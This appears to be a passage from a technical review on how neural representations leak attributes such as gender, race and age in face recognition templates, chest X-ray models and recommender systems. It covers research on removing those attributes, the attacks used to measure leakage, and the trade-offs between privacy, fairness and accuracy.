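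For each of the 12 tasks, the representation $h$ improved the prediction of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than the prediction of the task label. For example, the representation from a network trained to detect smiles helped an attacker infer whether someone had the label "white". When Stadler and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, its leakage fell but another attribute's leakage rose, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They also prove a general limit for tasks with uncertain labels.

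A gender classifier does not need to encode race, though it is hard to stop it from doing so. In face recognition, by contrast, the label is the person's identity, which implies their gender.

### Gender in face templates

A face recognition system stores a representation of each enrolled person, called a template. To check someone's identity, it computes a representation of a new photograph and accepts the person if the similarity to the stored template exceeds a threshold. Anyone who steals or receives a database of templates can infer people's gender, age and ethnicity from it. Researchers have developed protected templates that are meant to preserve identity and hide these other attributes.

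*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that protected face templates hide gender. Face recognition systems tend to rate two strangers as more alike if they have the same gender. To stay accurate, a protected system must keep similar faces close together. Since no system separates people perfectly, some strangers also stay close, and most of them share a gender. An attacker can therefore compare a protected template with those of people whose gender is known, and guess the most common gender among the closest matches.

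Even a small difference in similarity can be enough. Suppose that scores for pairs of a man and a woman are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, while scores for same-gender pairs have mean 0.5 and the same variance. A guess based on one random comparison would be right about 60% of the time. But if the attacker's database contains equal numbers of men and women, someone in it with a score of 3 shares the target's gender with probability

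$$\frac{e^{0.5\cdot 3 - 0.125}}{1+e^{0.5\cdot 3 - 0.125}} \approx 0.80$$

The closest faces are thus much better evidence than typical ones.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues tested an attack on two systems. PFRNet uses an autoencoder to separate gender from identity. PE-MIU cuts each template into blocks and shuffles them, then realigns them when comparing templates. PE-MIU's developers had reported gender accuracy of 45% to 52%, about chance. With the best settings, the attack's gender accuracy averaged about 79% on PFRNet and 89% on PE-MIU, so the paper's headline figure of up to about 90% fits PE-MIU better than PFRNet.

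The attack made much more difference for PE-MIU than for PFRNet. The best ordinary classifier from each test averaged 63% for PE-MIU, but already 76% for PFRNet. Shuffling hinders a classifier that relies on each number being in a fixed place, but not the system's own comparison function, which has to work despite the shuffling to recognise anyone.

The argument depends on properties of faces. Osorio-Roig and colleagues mention that commercial iris recognition systems do not rate people of the same gender as more alike, although other researchers have predicted gender from iris images. Recognition can therefore be accurate without this pattern. Osorio-Roig and colleagues also cite evidence that face recognition could use features unrelated to gender and race, with some loss of accuracy.

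### Newer protection for face templates

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) state the limit more generally in *TEMPER*. If a template determines who someone is, it also determines their gender, so it can't be independent of gender. But a stranger may still be unable to infer gender from it. If a system gave everyone a random number, someone with the register could use the number to look up a person's gender, but an attacker who had seen only other people's numbers would have to guess. Öztürk and colleagues therefore aim to protect only people whose templates the attacker has not already labelled.

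TEMPER shortens a 512-number embedding with a linear map. The map starts from the principal components, the directions in which faces vary most. Training then adjusts the map to make an adversary uncertain about gender rather than confidently wrong. Another term in the training objective keeps the similarity between templates of the same person close to its original value.

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, using the best of four types of attacker, one of which took a vote among the nearest templates. They averaged accuracy over men and women, so chance is 50%. The last column shows how many pairs of photographs of the same person each system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs showing different people.

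| Protection | Attacker's gender accuracy | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Keeping 22 principal components | 58.4% | 82.3% |
| PE-MIU | at most 52.5% | 64.7% |
| FaRM | at most 52.5% | 76.7% |
| TEMPER | at most 52.5% | 82.4% |

LEACE reduced a linear attacker's accuracy to 48.0%, but a nonlinear attacker still reached 96.0%, as high as with no protection. PFRNet could not lower leakage below 92% without rejecting almost everyone. When PE-MIU used large blocks, an attacker that worked out their order came within 11 percentage points of its accuracy on unprotected templates.

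The method in the second row of the table shortened the templates without using gender labels, so it shows how much shortening alone reduces leakage. When TEMPER also kept 22 dimensions, shortening accounted for more than 80% of its reduction in leakage, and adversarial training accounted for the rest.

TEMPER's near-chance results are less secure for ethnicity than for gender. With four ethnic groups, chance accuracy is 25%. TEMPER kept 79.6% of genuine matches while holding attackers to at most 27.5% accuracy, but those attackers had trained on a different collection of faces. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on some of the people in the test collection and tested them on others, the attackers exceeded 27.5% at every TEMPER setting tried. In one case, their accuracy rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. For gender, accuracy rose to 53.6% at one setting where it had been near chance, but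 stayed at or below 52.5% at another, which kept 22 dimensions.

Protection can also affect fairness. Without it, the system wrongly matched women with other people almost twice as often as it did men. At a milder TEMPER setting, with 57.0% gender leakage, these false match rates were nearly equal. However, the system wrongly rejected 7.8% of genuine pairs for women and 4.5% for men, compared with 2.3% overall without protection.

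Another approach is to stop storing templates and instead train a small neural network for each enrolled person to decide whether a new face belongs to that person. Groß, Heindorf and Terhörst (2025) do this in *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems*. The attack of Osorio-Roig and colleagues scored between 50.0% and 50.3% on this system when guessing gender. Groß and colleagues explain that the attack always guessed the same gender because the personal networks do not score faces on a common scale.

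When an attacker guesses the same gender for every face, its 50% score is not evidence that gender information is absent. Groß and colleagues did not test an attacker that adjusts the scores or learns from the networks' weights. Their system also needs 7.6 times as much storage and makes more errors. On one collection, it wrongly rejected 5.6% of genuine attempts with one face encoder, compared with 3.9% for ordinary templates, and 9.9% with another, compared with 3.6%.

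Encryption offers stronger protection without trying to separate gender from identity. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) found that three template-protection schemes, including PE-MIU's shuffling, still leaked gender, age and ethnicity. Adding random noise hid these attributes but made recognition worse. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare templates without decrypting them, reduced attackers to guessing.

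Encrypting face templates hides gender from anyone without the private key, but does not remove it. Osorio-Roig and colleagues pointed out that someone with the key could decrypt the templates and reliably predict gender from them.

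## Sex in chest X-rays, and what complete removal costs

Medical diagnosis is a less extreme case than face recognition, where the task label determines a person's gender. Many diseases are more common in one sex, so an accurate diagnosis reveals a little about the patient's sex. Removing even that little makes diagnosis less accurate, and researchers have calculated this loss in theory and measured it on chest X-rays.

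Concern about medical images became prominent in 2022 with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues. Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, and the networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from hospitals outside the training data. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. The researchers could not trace the information about race to any part of the image, and doubted that anyone could make medical models "colorblind".

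Other kinds of image may reveal less about race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. The networks predicted race less accurately, and apparently relied on known confounders to do so.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on race labels, whereas Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained theirs only to detect disease. Probes still found a lot of information about age, race and sex in $h$, so overlearning occurs in medical networks too.

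### How much sex remains after removal

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, studied networks that detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart in X-rays from the CheXpert collection. To create a difference in prevalence, they deleted half of the images of women with the disease. In the edema test set, prevalence was then 20.5% for women and 30.9% for men. Probes recovered sex from the ordinary networks with an AUROC of 0.98.

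An AUROC of 0.98 means that if you pick one man and one woman at random, the probe ranks them correctly 98% of the time. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on how large the groups are. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in two equally large groups, 0.98 corresponds to an accuracy of about 93%, and 0.62 to about 59%. AUROC also measures how well the networks detect the disease.

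Very little of the 0.98 can come from the task label. By the formula in the first section, someone who knew only whether each patient had edema could predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.55.

Parikh and colleagues also compared removal methods on edema images with the original prevalences, training each network once. For each method, the table shows the range of results across the settings they tried.

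| Method | Sex, strongest probe | Edema |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LEACE | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Fair normalizing flows | 0.56–0.85 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Kernel penalty on group differences | 0.51–0.65 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Obliviator | 0.50–0.51 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Releasing only a score, without using sex | 0.51 | 0.83 |

After LEACE, a nonlinear probe could still use almost all the information about sex. In separate runs, adversarial training left an AUROC of about 0.95 for predicting sex. Obliviator hid sex but made the diagnosis clearly worse. The last row is encouraging for privacy because a hospital that needs to share only a disease score can hide sex without making the diagnosis much worse.

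For their main experiments, Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows, which use reversible networks to match the distributions of men's and women's representations. At the strongest setting, this lowered the AUROC for sex from 0.98 to 0.62 in the edema networks, while the AUROC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Sex was still detectable, so these experiments test approximate removal.

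### Why equal decision rates cause errors

If a representation is independent of sex, a system that decides from it alone gives positive decisions to the same share of men and women, which is called demographic parity. If the disease is more common in one group, some of these decisions must be wrong.

Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the prevalences in the two groups, $e_0$ and $e_1$ their error rates, and $q$ the share of each group that the system flags as ill. In any group, the share of people flagged minus the share who are ill equals the false alarms minus the missed cases. The error rate is the *sum* of the false alarms and the missed cases, so it is at least as large as the size of that difference. Therefore

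$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |q-\pi_0| + |q-\pi_1| \;\ge\; |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Zhao and Gordon proved this bound for learned representations in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). The bound assumes a yes-or-no label, yes-or-no decisions and exact demographic parity between two groups, and it holds for every algorithm and any amount of training data. If the two groups' decision rates differ slightly, the bound falls by the difference.

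Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. The next table shows the fewest errors possible when the system flags the same share of both groups.

| Share flagged | Errors in A | Errors in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% (missed cases) | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% (missed cases) | 10% (false alarms) | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% (false alarms) | 20% |
| 40% | 10% (false alarms) | 30% (false alarms) | 40% |

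The two groups' error rates always add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The choice of $q$ determines how the errors are split between the groups. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can hide this. If only a tenth of the patients belong to B, flagging 30% of each group gives an overall error rate of 2%, with all the errors in B.

The bound rules out perfect accuracy under parity, but real classifiers make mistakes anyway. If a classifier is already wrong about 15% of each group, its error rates add up to 30%, which is above the minimum the bound sets, so the bound does not imply that parity would make the classifier worse.

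### Two kinds of invariance

Marginal invariance means that $p(h\mid a) = p(h)$. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same task label, so that $p(h\mid y,a) = p(h\mid y)$. If the system decides from $h$ alone and applies the same rule to every $h$, each implies a different standard of fairness. Marginal invariance implies demographic parity, while class-conditional invariance implies equality of odds, also called equalised odds, which means that ill people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, and healthy people in both groups are also equally likely to be flagged.

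When prevalence differs between two groups, a useful classifier cannot have both the same error rates and the same overall flag rate in each. Suppose it flags a share $t$ of the ill and a share $f$ of the healthy in both groups. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, it flags $0.3t+0.7f$ of group A and $0.1t+0.9f$ of group B. The difference is $0.2(t-f)$, which is zero only if $t=f$, and a classifier with $t=f$ is useless because it flags healthy people as often as ill ones.

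In the second row of the last table, the system flags 20% of each group with as few errors as possible. This parity makes the error rates unequal. The system finds only two thirds of the ill people in A but all of those in B, and it raises false alarms for 11% of the healthy people in B and none in A.

Class-conditional invariance has drawbacks too. If a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups, a flagged person has a 77% probability of being ill in A but only 47% in B. A doctor who did not know this would trust a positive result too much for patients in B. Class-conditional invariance can also hide real differences among the ill. If women with a disease tend to have it more severely than men, their representations must still have the same distribution as the men's, so the same $h$ will mean a different severity for each sex.

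Class-conditional invariance has one practical advantage over marginal invariance. If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in those who have it, the marginal distributions of $h$ generally change, but the class-conditional distributions do not. Parikh and colleagues trained networks on data with equal prevalences across groups and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalences. With marginal removal, the difference between the groups' decision rates rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional removal, the difference between their error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

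### Results on census data and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues ran the same comparison on five sets of tabular data. The clearest result comes from a Dutch census with records of 60,420 people. The task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation from details such as age, education and household size, while hiding their sex. In the original data, 33% of women and 63% of men have such a job. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women with high-level jobs, so the shares in the training data were about 20% of women and 62% of men.

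The parity gap in the next table is the difference between the shares of men and women who receive a positive decision. The equalised-odds gap is the difference between men's and women's error rates among people with the same label. Both kinds of removal used normalizing flows at the strongest setting.

| | Census, no removal | Census, marginal | Census, class-conditional | Edema, no removal | Edema, marginal | Edema, class-conditional |
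|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task AUROC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AUROC for sex, same label | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the census data, marginal removal hid sex almost completely and nearly eliminated the parity gap. But it increased the equalised-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and made the predictions much worse. It also made sex slightly easier to predict among people with the same label (third row), which helps to explain both problems. To make the overall distributions match, the method had to treat men and women with similar jobs differently.

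Class-conditional removal avoided most of this damage. A probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.68, but the same formula as before gives about 0.71 for the occupation label alone. The remaining leakage is therefore no larger than what an accurate prediction of occupation would reveal.

The other tabular datasets mostly show the same pattern. Marginal removal increased the equalised-odds gap in four of the five. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Class-conditional removal reduced the gap in four of the five.

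The X-ray results are much less alarming. Marginal removal halved the equalised-odds gap in the edema networks and barely affected the diagnosis. At a medium setting, the gap fell further, from 0.10 to 0.02, but it rose to 0.05 at the strongest. The gap also fell and then rose in the networks for an enlarged heart. This is probably because the ordinary networks flagged men too often, which moderate removal corrected and stronger removal overcorrected.

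### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Parikh and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy under marginal removal to the prevalence bound, but the bound can explain only part of the loss. With the original census prevalences, exact parity requires the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 30%. After marginal removal, they added up to 70%.

In a further experiment on the census data, Parikh and colleagues adjusted only the network's final score so that it had the same distribution for men and women. This gave a parity gap of 0.01 and a task AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 when they changed the whole representation. About half of the loss in AUROC therefore came from hiding sex in all of $h$ instead of only in the score. The equalised-odds gap was still 0.26, so this method did not avoid the conflict between the two standards of fairness.

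Equal decision rates don't require removing sex from $h$, but a hospital that shares representations for many purposes does need to remove it and may have to accept the larger loss.

### What perfect erasure can keep

The prevalence bound concerns one known task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much of a representation $h$ can be kept for *any* purpose after perfectly erasing an attribute $a$. Under the assumptions listed below, its theorem gives the same limit as the formula in the section on biographies: if the erased version $z$ is independent of $a$, then $I(z;h) \le H(h\mid a)$.

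- The erasure uses only $h$ and has no separate access to the attribute.
- There are finitely many possible representations and groups.
- No representation occurs in more than one group, so $h$ fully determines $a$.
- There are more possible representations than groups.

The limit itself needs less than this, since the earlier derivation did not require the groups to be separate.

The limit is surprisingly generous, because perfect erasure has to remove only the information that $h$ contains about $a$, which is at most one bit for two groups. But the information that remains may be useless. Suppose that $h$ records only a person's group and whether they are ill, that the groups are equally large, and that 30% of group A and 70% of group B are ill. One way to erase the group is to set $z=0$ for the ill in A and the healthy in B, and $z=1$ for everyone else. Then $z=0$ for 30% of the people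 in each group, so $z$ contains no information about the group.

This erasure reaches the theoretical limit, with $z$ keeping 0.88 of the 1.88 bits in the original $h$. However, someone can work out from $z$ whether a person is ill only if they also know the person's group. Half of the people with each value of $z$ are ill, so $z$ alone gives no information about illness. A high score for retained information therefore doesn't guarantee a useful diagnosis.

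This example works because the two groups' distributions are permutations of each other, with the same probabilities (30% and 70%) attached to different representations. According to the paper, the limit cannot be reached when the distributions differ in other ways. That is true if the erasure always maps each $h$ to the same $z$, but not if it can use randomness. Suppose A has two representations with probabilities 70% and 30%, and B has two with probabilities of 50% each.

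- In A, the common representation becomes $z_1$ five times out of seven and $z_3$ otherwise. The rare one becomes $z_2$.
- In B, the first representation becomes $z_1$. The second becomes $z_2$ with probability 0.6 and $z_3$ with probability 0.4.

In both groups, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ now have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and anyone who knows the group can still recover the original representation.

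On artificial data that met the conditions, the paper's method reached the limit, while LEACE leaked the attribute and two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lost much of the other information. Real embeddings are harder because the method has to estimate each group's distribution from a finite sample in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

### Why a representation reveals more than its task

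Erasing one attribute leaves all the others. A more ambitious goal is least privilege, a principle from computer security by which a program gets only the access it needs. Applied to representations, it means $h$ should reveal only the task label and whatever can be inferred from that label.

Stadler and colleagues made this precise with the same two attackers as in their face experiments, one who sees only the task label $y$ and a second who also sees $h$. The representation satisfies least privilege at level $\gamma$ if, for every possible attribute $s$,

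$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } s \text{ from } h \text{ and } y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } s \text{ from } y]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

They proved that no representation can satisfy this condition and also improve the accuracy of guessing the task label by a factor of more than $2^{\gamma}$. For example, if $h$ raises that accuracy from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then for some attribute the second attacker also gains a factor of about 1.6 or more.

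The theorem assumes that the sets of possible inputs, labels and attributes are finite and that attackers guess as well as possible. Its most important assumption is that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. This fits chest X-rays fairly well, because software extracts their labels from radiologists' reports and can make mistakes.

The theorem does not apply if the input determines the label with certainty, because the encoder can then output the label and nothing else. When the label is uncertain, the encoder can only output evidence from the image, such as how clouded the lungs look. This evidence varies among patients with the same label, so it reveals something about the image that the label does not.

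Stadler and colleagues' theorem rules out a useful representation that reveals nothing beyond its task when the labels are uncertain. It does not establish which attribute leaks. The leaked attribute could be harmless, such as whether an X-ray looks ambiguous, so the theorem does not rule out hiding sex. Stadler and colleagues accept that removal can sometimes limit the leakage of one chosen attribute, and that a definition restricted to a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off.

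### Is some encoding necessary?

Parikh and colleagues conclude that encoded demographic information is often necessary for the fairest and most accurate predictions. This is convincing for the census data, where an accurate prediction of occupation reveals a lot about sex, but less so for edema, where the label alone predicts sex with an AUROC of about 0.55, only slightly above chance.

Calibration provides a better argument in the X-ray case. The ordinary edema networks estimated women's average risk correctly and men's about one percentage point too low. After marginal removal, they overestimated women's risk by 6.9 points and underestimated men's by 3.2. Class-conditional removal led to errors of 5.0 and 2.3 points in the same directions. The networks had evidently used signs of sex to account for the difference in prevalence.

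But deleting images had created that difference. The figures for the edema test set imply that before the deletion, about 34% of women's images and 31% of men's showed edema. A network trained on the reduced data would underestimate women's risk in a hospital with the original prevalences. Information about sex improves calibration only if sex is related to the disease in the same way where the network is used as in the training data. A hospital also usually knows a patient's sex and could give it to the final classifier instead of relying on $h$ for it.

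The strongest case for removal comes from Yang and colleagues. For several combinations of disease and attribute, they found that networks that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger differences in error rates between groups. The correlations they highlight range from 0.59 to 0.82. Networks that encoded the attribute less were also often fairer in hospitals outside the training data. These correlations do not prove that encoding causes unfairness, since a change in the training settings could affect both. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

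In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six image networks whose original training data did not include the X-rays used in the test. A linear probe predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.942. They then removed the linear signal for sex and retrained linear classifiers for ten findings, such as edema and pneumonia. The average AUROC for these findings fell by less than 0.001. Removing the signal for heart failure, which was harder to predict from the representations than sex, lowered it by 0.018. The classifiers therefore hardly depended on sex, the clearest demographic signal in $h$.

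A nonlinear probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 after this removal, so the experiment does not show that sex could be completely erased without harming diagnosis. Kim and colleagues also tried a form of nonlinear removal on five attributes, and removing sex and race again affected diagnosis least. When they linearly removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, diagnosis got worse, but the differences in performance between sexes and between age groups did not shrink.

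Parikh and colleagues agree that ordinary networks encode too much demographic information. All of theirs encoded more than accurate prediction required, and they recommend reducing it to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair. Yang and colleagues' results support reducing the encoding but not necessarily eliminating it, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Parikh and colleagues also suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal *because* it was incomplete. Their own adversarially trained edema networks fit this explanation, with an equalised-odds gap of 0.03 even though probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.95.

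This compromise is much less useful for privacy. If a network encodes only as much about a patient's sex, race or age as fair predictions require, an attacker may still be able to infer these attributes. Keeping them secret requires marginal invariance, and the prevalence bound then applies in full.

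## Gender and age in recommender systems trained on user behaviour

A recommender system for films or music may have only a record of what each user clicked, played or rated, with no picture or description of the user. Even when this record does not mention gender or age, attackers can predict both from the representations that the system computes.

### How viewing habits become a user embedding

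Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which recommends items chosen by people with similar histories. Training gives every user an embedding $h$, often of only a few dozen numbers, and every item a vector of the same length. In the simplest systems, an item's score for a user is the dot product of the two, and the user sees the items with the highest scores. Training adjusts the numbers until the items people chose score higher than those they didn't.

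Users with similar tastes get similar embeddings, and tastes differ somewhat by gender and age. The difference can be small for each item. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men have watched each of 100 films. A guess at someone's gender based on one of these films would be right 55% of the time. A guess based on how many of the 100 they have watched would be right about 88% of the time, if people choose each film independently. An embedding that predicts who will watch such films is likely to contain something close to this count.

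### Adv-MultVAE

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, tried to remove gender from a recommender called MultVAE. Its input is a list with a 1 for every item in the user's history and a 0 for every other item. The encoder uses this list to compute a mean and a spread for each number in $h$, then draws each number from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A decoder turns $h$ into a score for every item. Training raises the scores of the items in the user's history and keeps the distributions close to a standard normal one.

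Adv-MultVAE adds an adversary that predicts gender from $h$, connected through a gradient reversal layer. Ganhör and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 3,416 films, and on a Last.fm music dataset, with 19,972 users and 99,639 tracks. Because men make up 72% of the film users and 78% of the music users, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of women and men classified correctly. Chance is 0.5. The test users were not in the training data.

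NDCG, in the second row of the table, measures recommendation quality. It is higher when items the user chose appear near the top of the ten recommendations.

| | Films, MultVAE | Films, Adv-MultVAE | Music, MultVAE | Music, Adv-MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's balanced accuracy | 0.707 | 0.572 | 0.717 | 0.609 |
| NDCG | 0.621 | 0.593 | 0.211 | 0.206 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of the leakage for films and half for music. As with tweets, newly trained attackers did better than the adversary at every adversary weight the researchers tried.

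Ganhör and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to overfitting rather than to the adversary. MultVAE makes its best recommendations early in training and then starts to overfit, while most of the gender information is removed from $h$ later. When they trained an ordinary MultVAE for the full time, its NDCG was 0.591 for films and 0.206 for music, not significantly different from Adv-MultVAE's. But a service that hides gender this way still has to train past the point where recommendations are best, so its users get slightly worse ones.

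Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*. They gave each attribute its own adversary with its own weight. The adversary for age predicts a number instead of a category, so the researchers measured leakage of age by the attacker's average error, as a percentage of the age scale. A larger error means less leakage. These are the results for films:

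| Attributes removed | Gender, balanced accuracy | Age, average error | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 14.5% | 0.627 |
| Gender | 59.1% | 14.5% | 0.612 |
| Age | 69.3% | 17.1% | 0.625 |
| Both | 57.1% | 16.9% | 0.612 |

Removing one attribute hardly affected the other. Removing both hid gender about as well as removing gender alone, as the two-point difference is well within the variation between test groups. On music data, prediction of gender fell from 67.0% to 52.8% when both were removed, but the error for age barely changed. Escobedo and colleagues suspect that the ages people state on Last.fm have little to do with their taste. They also tried 36 combinations of weights and reported the ones that removed the most, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

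### Matching groups instead of defeating an adversary

The best evidence that removal can work comes from methods without an adversary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, start from a finished recommender and change only the user embeddings. They don't need the training data. For each group, such as users under 35, they compare the distribution of embeddings with that of all users together, and reduce the difference. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the same kernel comparison that Saillenfest and Lemberger used for biographies. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, it can be written as

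$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \max_{f}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\,f(h) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,f(h)\big)$$

where $f$ ranges over a large family of smooth functions of limited size. The function $f$ plays a role like the adversary's, because it looks for a way to tell the groups apart. But while an adversary may fall behind the encoder, a formula gives the result for the best $f$ at every step. If the MMD reaches zero with the Gaussian kernel that Chen and colleagues use, no attacker can do better than chance.

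A second term in their objective tries to keep each user's previous top 20 recommendations in the same order.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) match the groups while the recommender is still training. Their method, *RAID*, uses the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to form the other. RAID repeatedly computes a target distribution and pulls every group towards it:

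$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\;\sum_i \lambda_i\,W_2^2(P_i, P) - \tau H(P)$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of group $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the users. The entropy term $H$ favours a spread-out target, because users with the same embedding would all get the same recommendations. Suppose $h$ is a single number, equal to 0 for men and 4 for women, and three quarters of the users are men. Without the entropy term, the target is 1, so $h$ changes by 1 for men and by 3 for women. The larger group changes less.

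Both methods require the gender or age of the users whose embeddings they change. A service that has never asked for this information would have to start collecting it to use either method.

The table lists a selection of the attackers' balanced accuracy results. The attackers were small neural networks. NMF, DMF and LightGCN are types of recommender.

| Data and recommender | Attribute | Chance | No removal | Adversarial training | Matching |
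|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chen and colleagues* | | | | | |
| MovieLens-1M, NMF | Gender | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.555 | 0.504 |
| MovieLens-1M, NMF | Age band | 0.333 | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.333 |
| Last.fm (LFM-2B), NMF | Country | 0.125 | 0.426 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| KuaiSAR (short videos), NMF | Anonymised trait | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.599 | 0.559 |
| *Feng and colleagues* | | | | | |
| MovieLens-1M, DMF | Gender | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.611 | 0.500 |
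| MovieLens-1M, DMF | Age band | 0.333 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Last.fm-360K, LightGCN | Gender | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.644 |
| Last.fm-360K, LightGCN | Age band | 0.333 | 0.579 | 0.551 | 0.476 |

Matching also reduced recommendation quality less than adversarial training did. Chen and colleagues report an average NDCG loss of 1.9% for matching and 6.3% for adversarial training, and Feng and colleagues report losses of 6.0% and 14.8%.

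Adversarial training sometimes increased leakage. With another recommender on Last.fm-360K, it raised the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender from 0.716 to 0.982. An encoder can defeat its adversary while making gender easy for an attacker to predict, as in the toy example in the section on tweets.

Last.fm-360K is also where RAID did worst. The LightGCN recommendations scored exactly the same before and after RAID, so the method may have barely changed the embeddings. In further runs on the same data and recommender, an attacker scored about 0.50, apparently at predicting gender, but NDCG fell from 0.057 to between 0.045 and 0.048, a much larger loss than the average of 6%.

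### How far to trust a score at chance

Both teams tried many attackers on MovieLens-1M, including decision trees, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers, several tree ensembles, and neural networks with one to four layers. The variety matters because a small measured difference between groups can still leak a lot. If $h$ is 0.01 for all women and −0.01 for all men, a kernel of $e^{-d^2}$ gives a squared MMD of only 0.0008, but everyone's gender can be read from $h$. A neural network with a penalty on large weights, like the main attacker in both papers, might miss such a difference. Decision trees are not affected by scale. After Chen and colleagues' method was applied, a decision tree scored 0.506 for gender and a random forest scored 0.502.

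The evidence for RAID is less clear. Six of its nine results for gender are exactly 0.5000, which is the score of an attacker that gives the same answer for everyone. Scores from random guessing would vary a little more. As with the personal face networks of Groß and colleagues, such a score is weak evidence that the information is gone. Some attackers did recover a little information about gender. A neural network scored 0.500 when Feng and colleagues gave it the genders of 20% of the users, and 0.533 when they gave it 80%.

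A support vector machine predicting gender after RAID scored 0.410, well below chance, so reversing its predictions would have given a score of 0.590. The same type of attacker scored 0.464 after Chen and colleagues' method.

A likely reason is that both methods match the groups across all users, including those later used to test the attacker. Suppose that some number in $h$ has exactly the same average for men and women overall, and that the attacker trains on 80% of the users. If the women in this training set happen to have a slightly higher average than the men, the women in the test set must have a lower average than the men, by four times as much. The attacker then learns a rule that is wrong for the test users. A simple model of this effect has 32 independent, normally distributed numbers per user and 1,709 people of each gender, which is the number of women in MovieLens-1M. In this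 model, the effect alone lowers a linear attacker's accuracy to about 42%. With a million people of each gender, the accuracy would be 49.7%, so the effect matters mainly for small services.

An attacker who knew how the defence worked could exploit this by reversing the answers. The "adaptive" attacks in Feng and colleagues' paper vary only the type of classifier and the amount of data. Neither team tested its defence against an attack designed for it, such as Song and Shmatikov's, which maps censored representations back to uncensored ones.

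### What the recommendations give away

An attacker without access to embeddings may still see someone's recommendations, for example in a shared screenshot. *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) describes itself as the first study to infer user attributes from recommendations alone. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) predicted gender from MovieLens-1M recommendations with 76.4% accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 72% of users, so the leak was modest. Zhang and Liu tested ordinary recommenders, with no attempt to remove gender.

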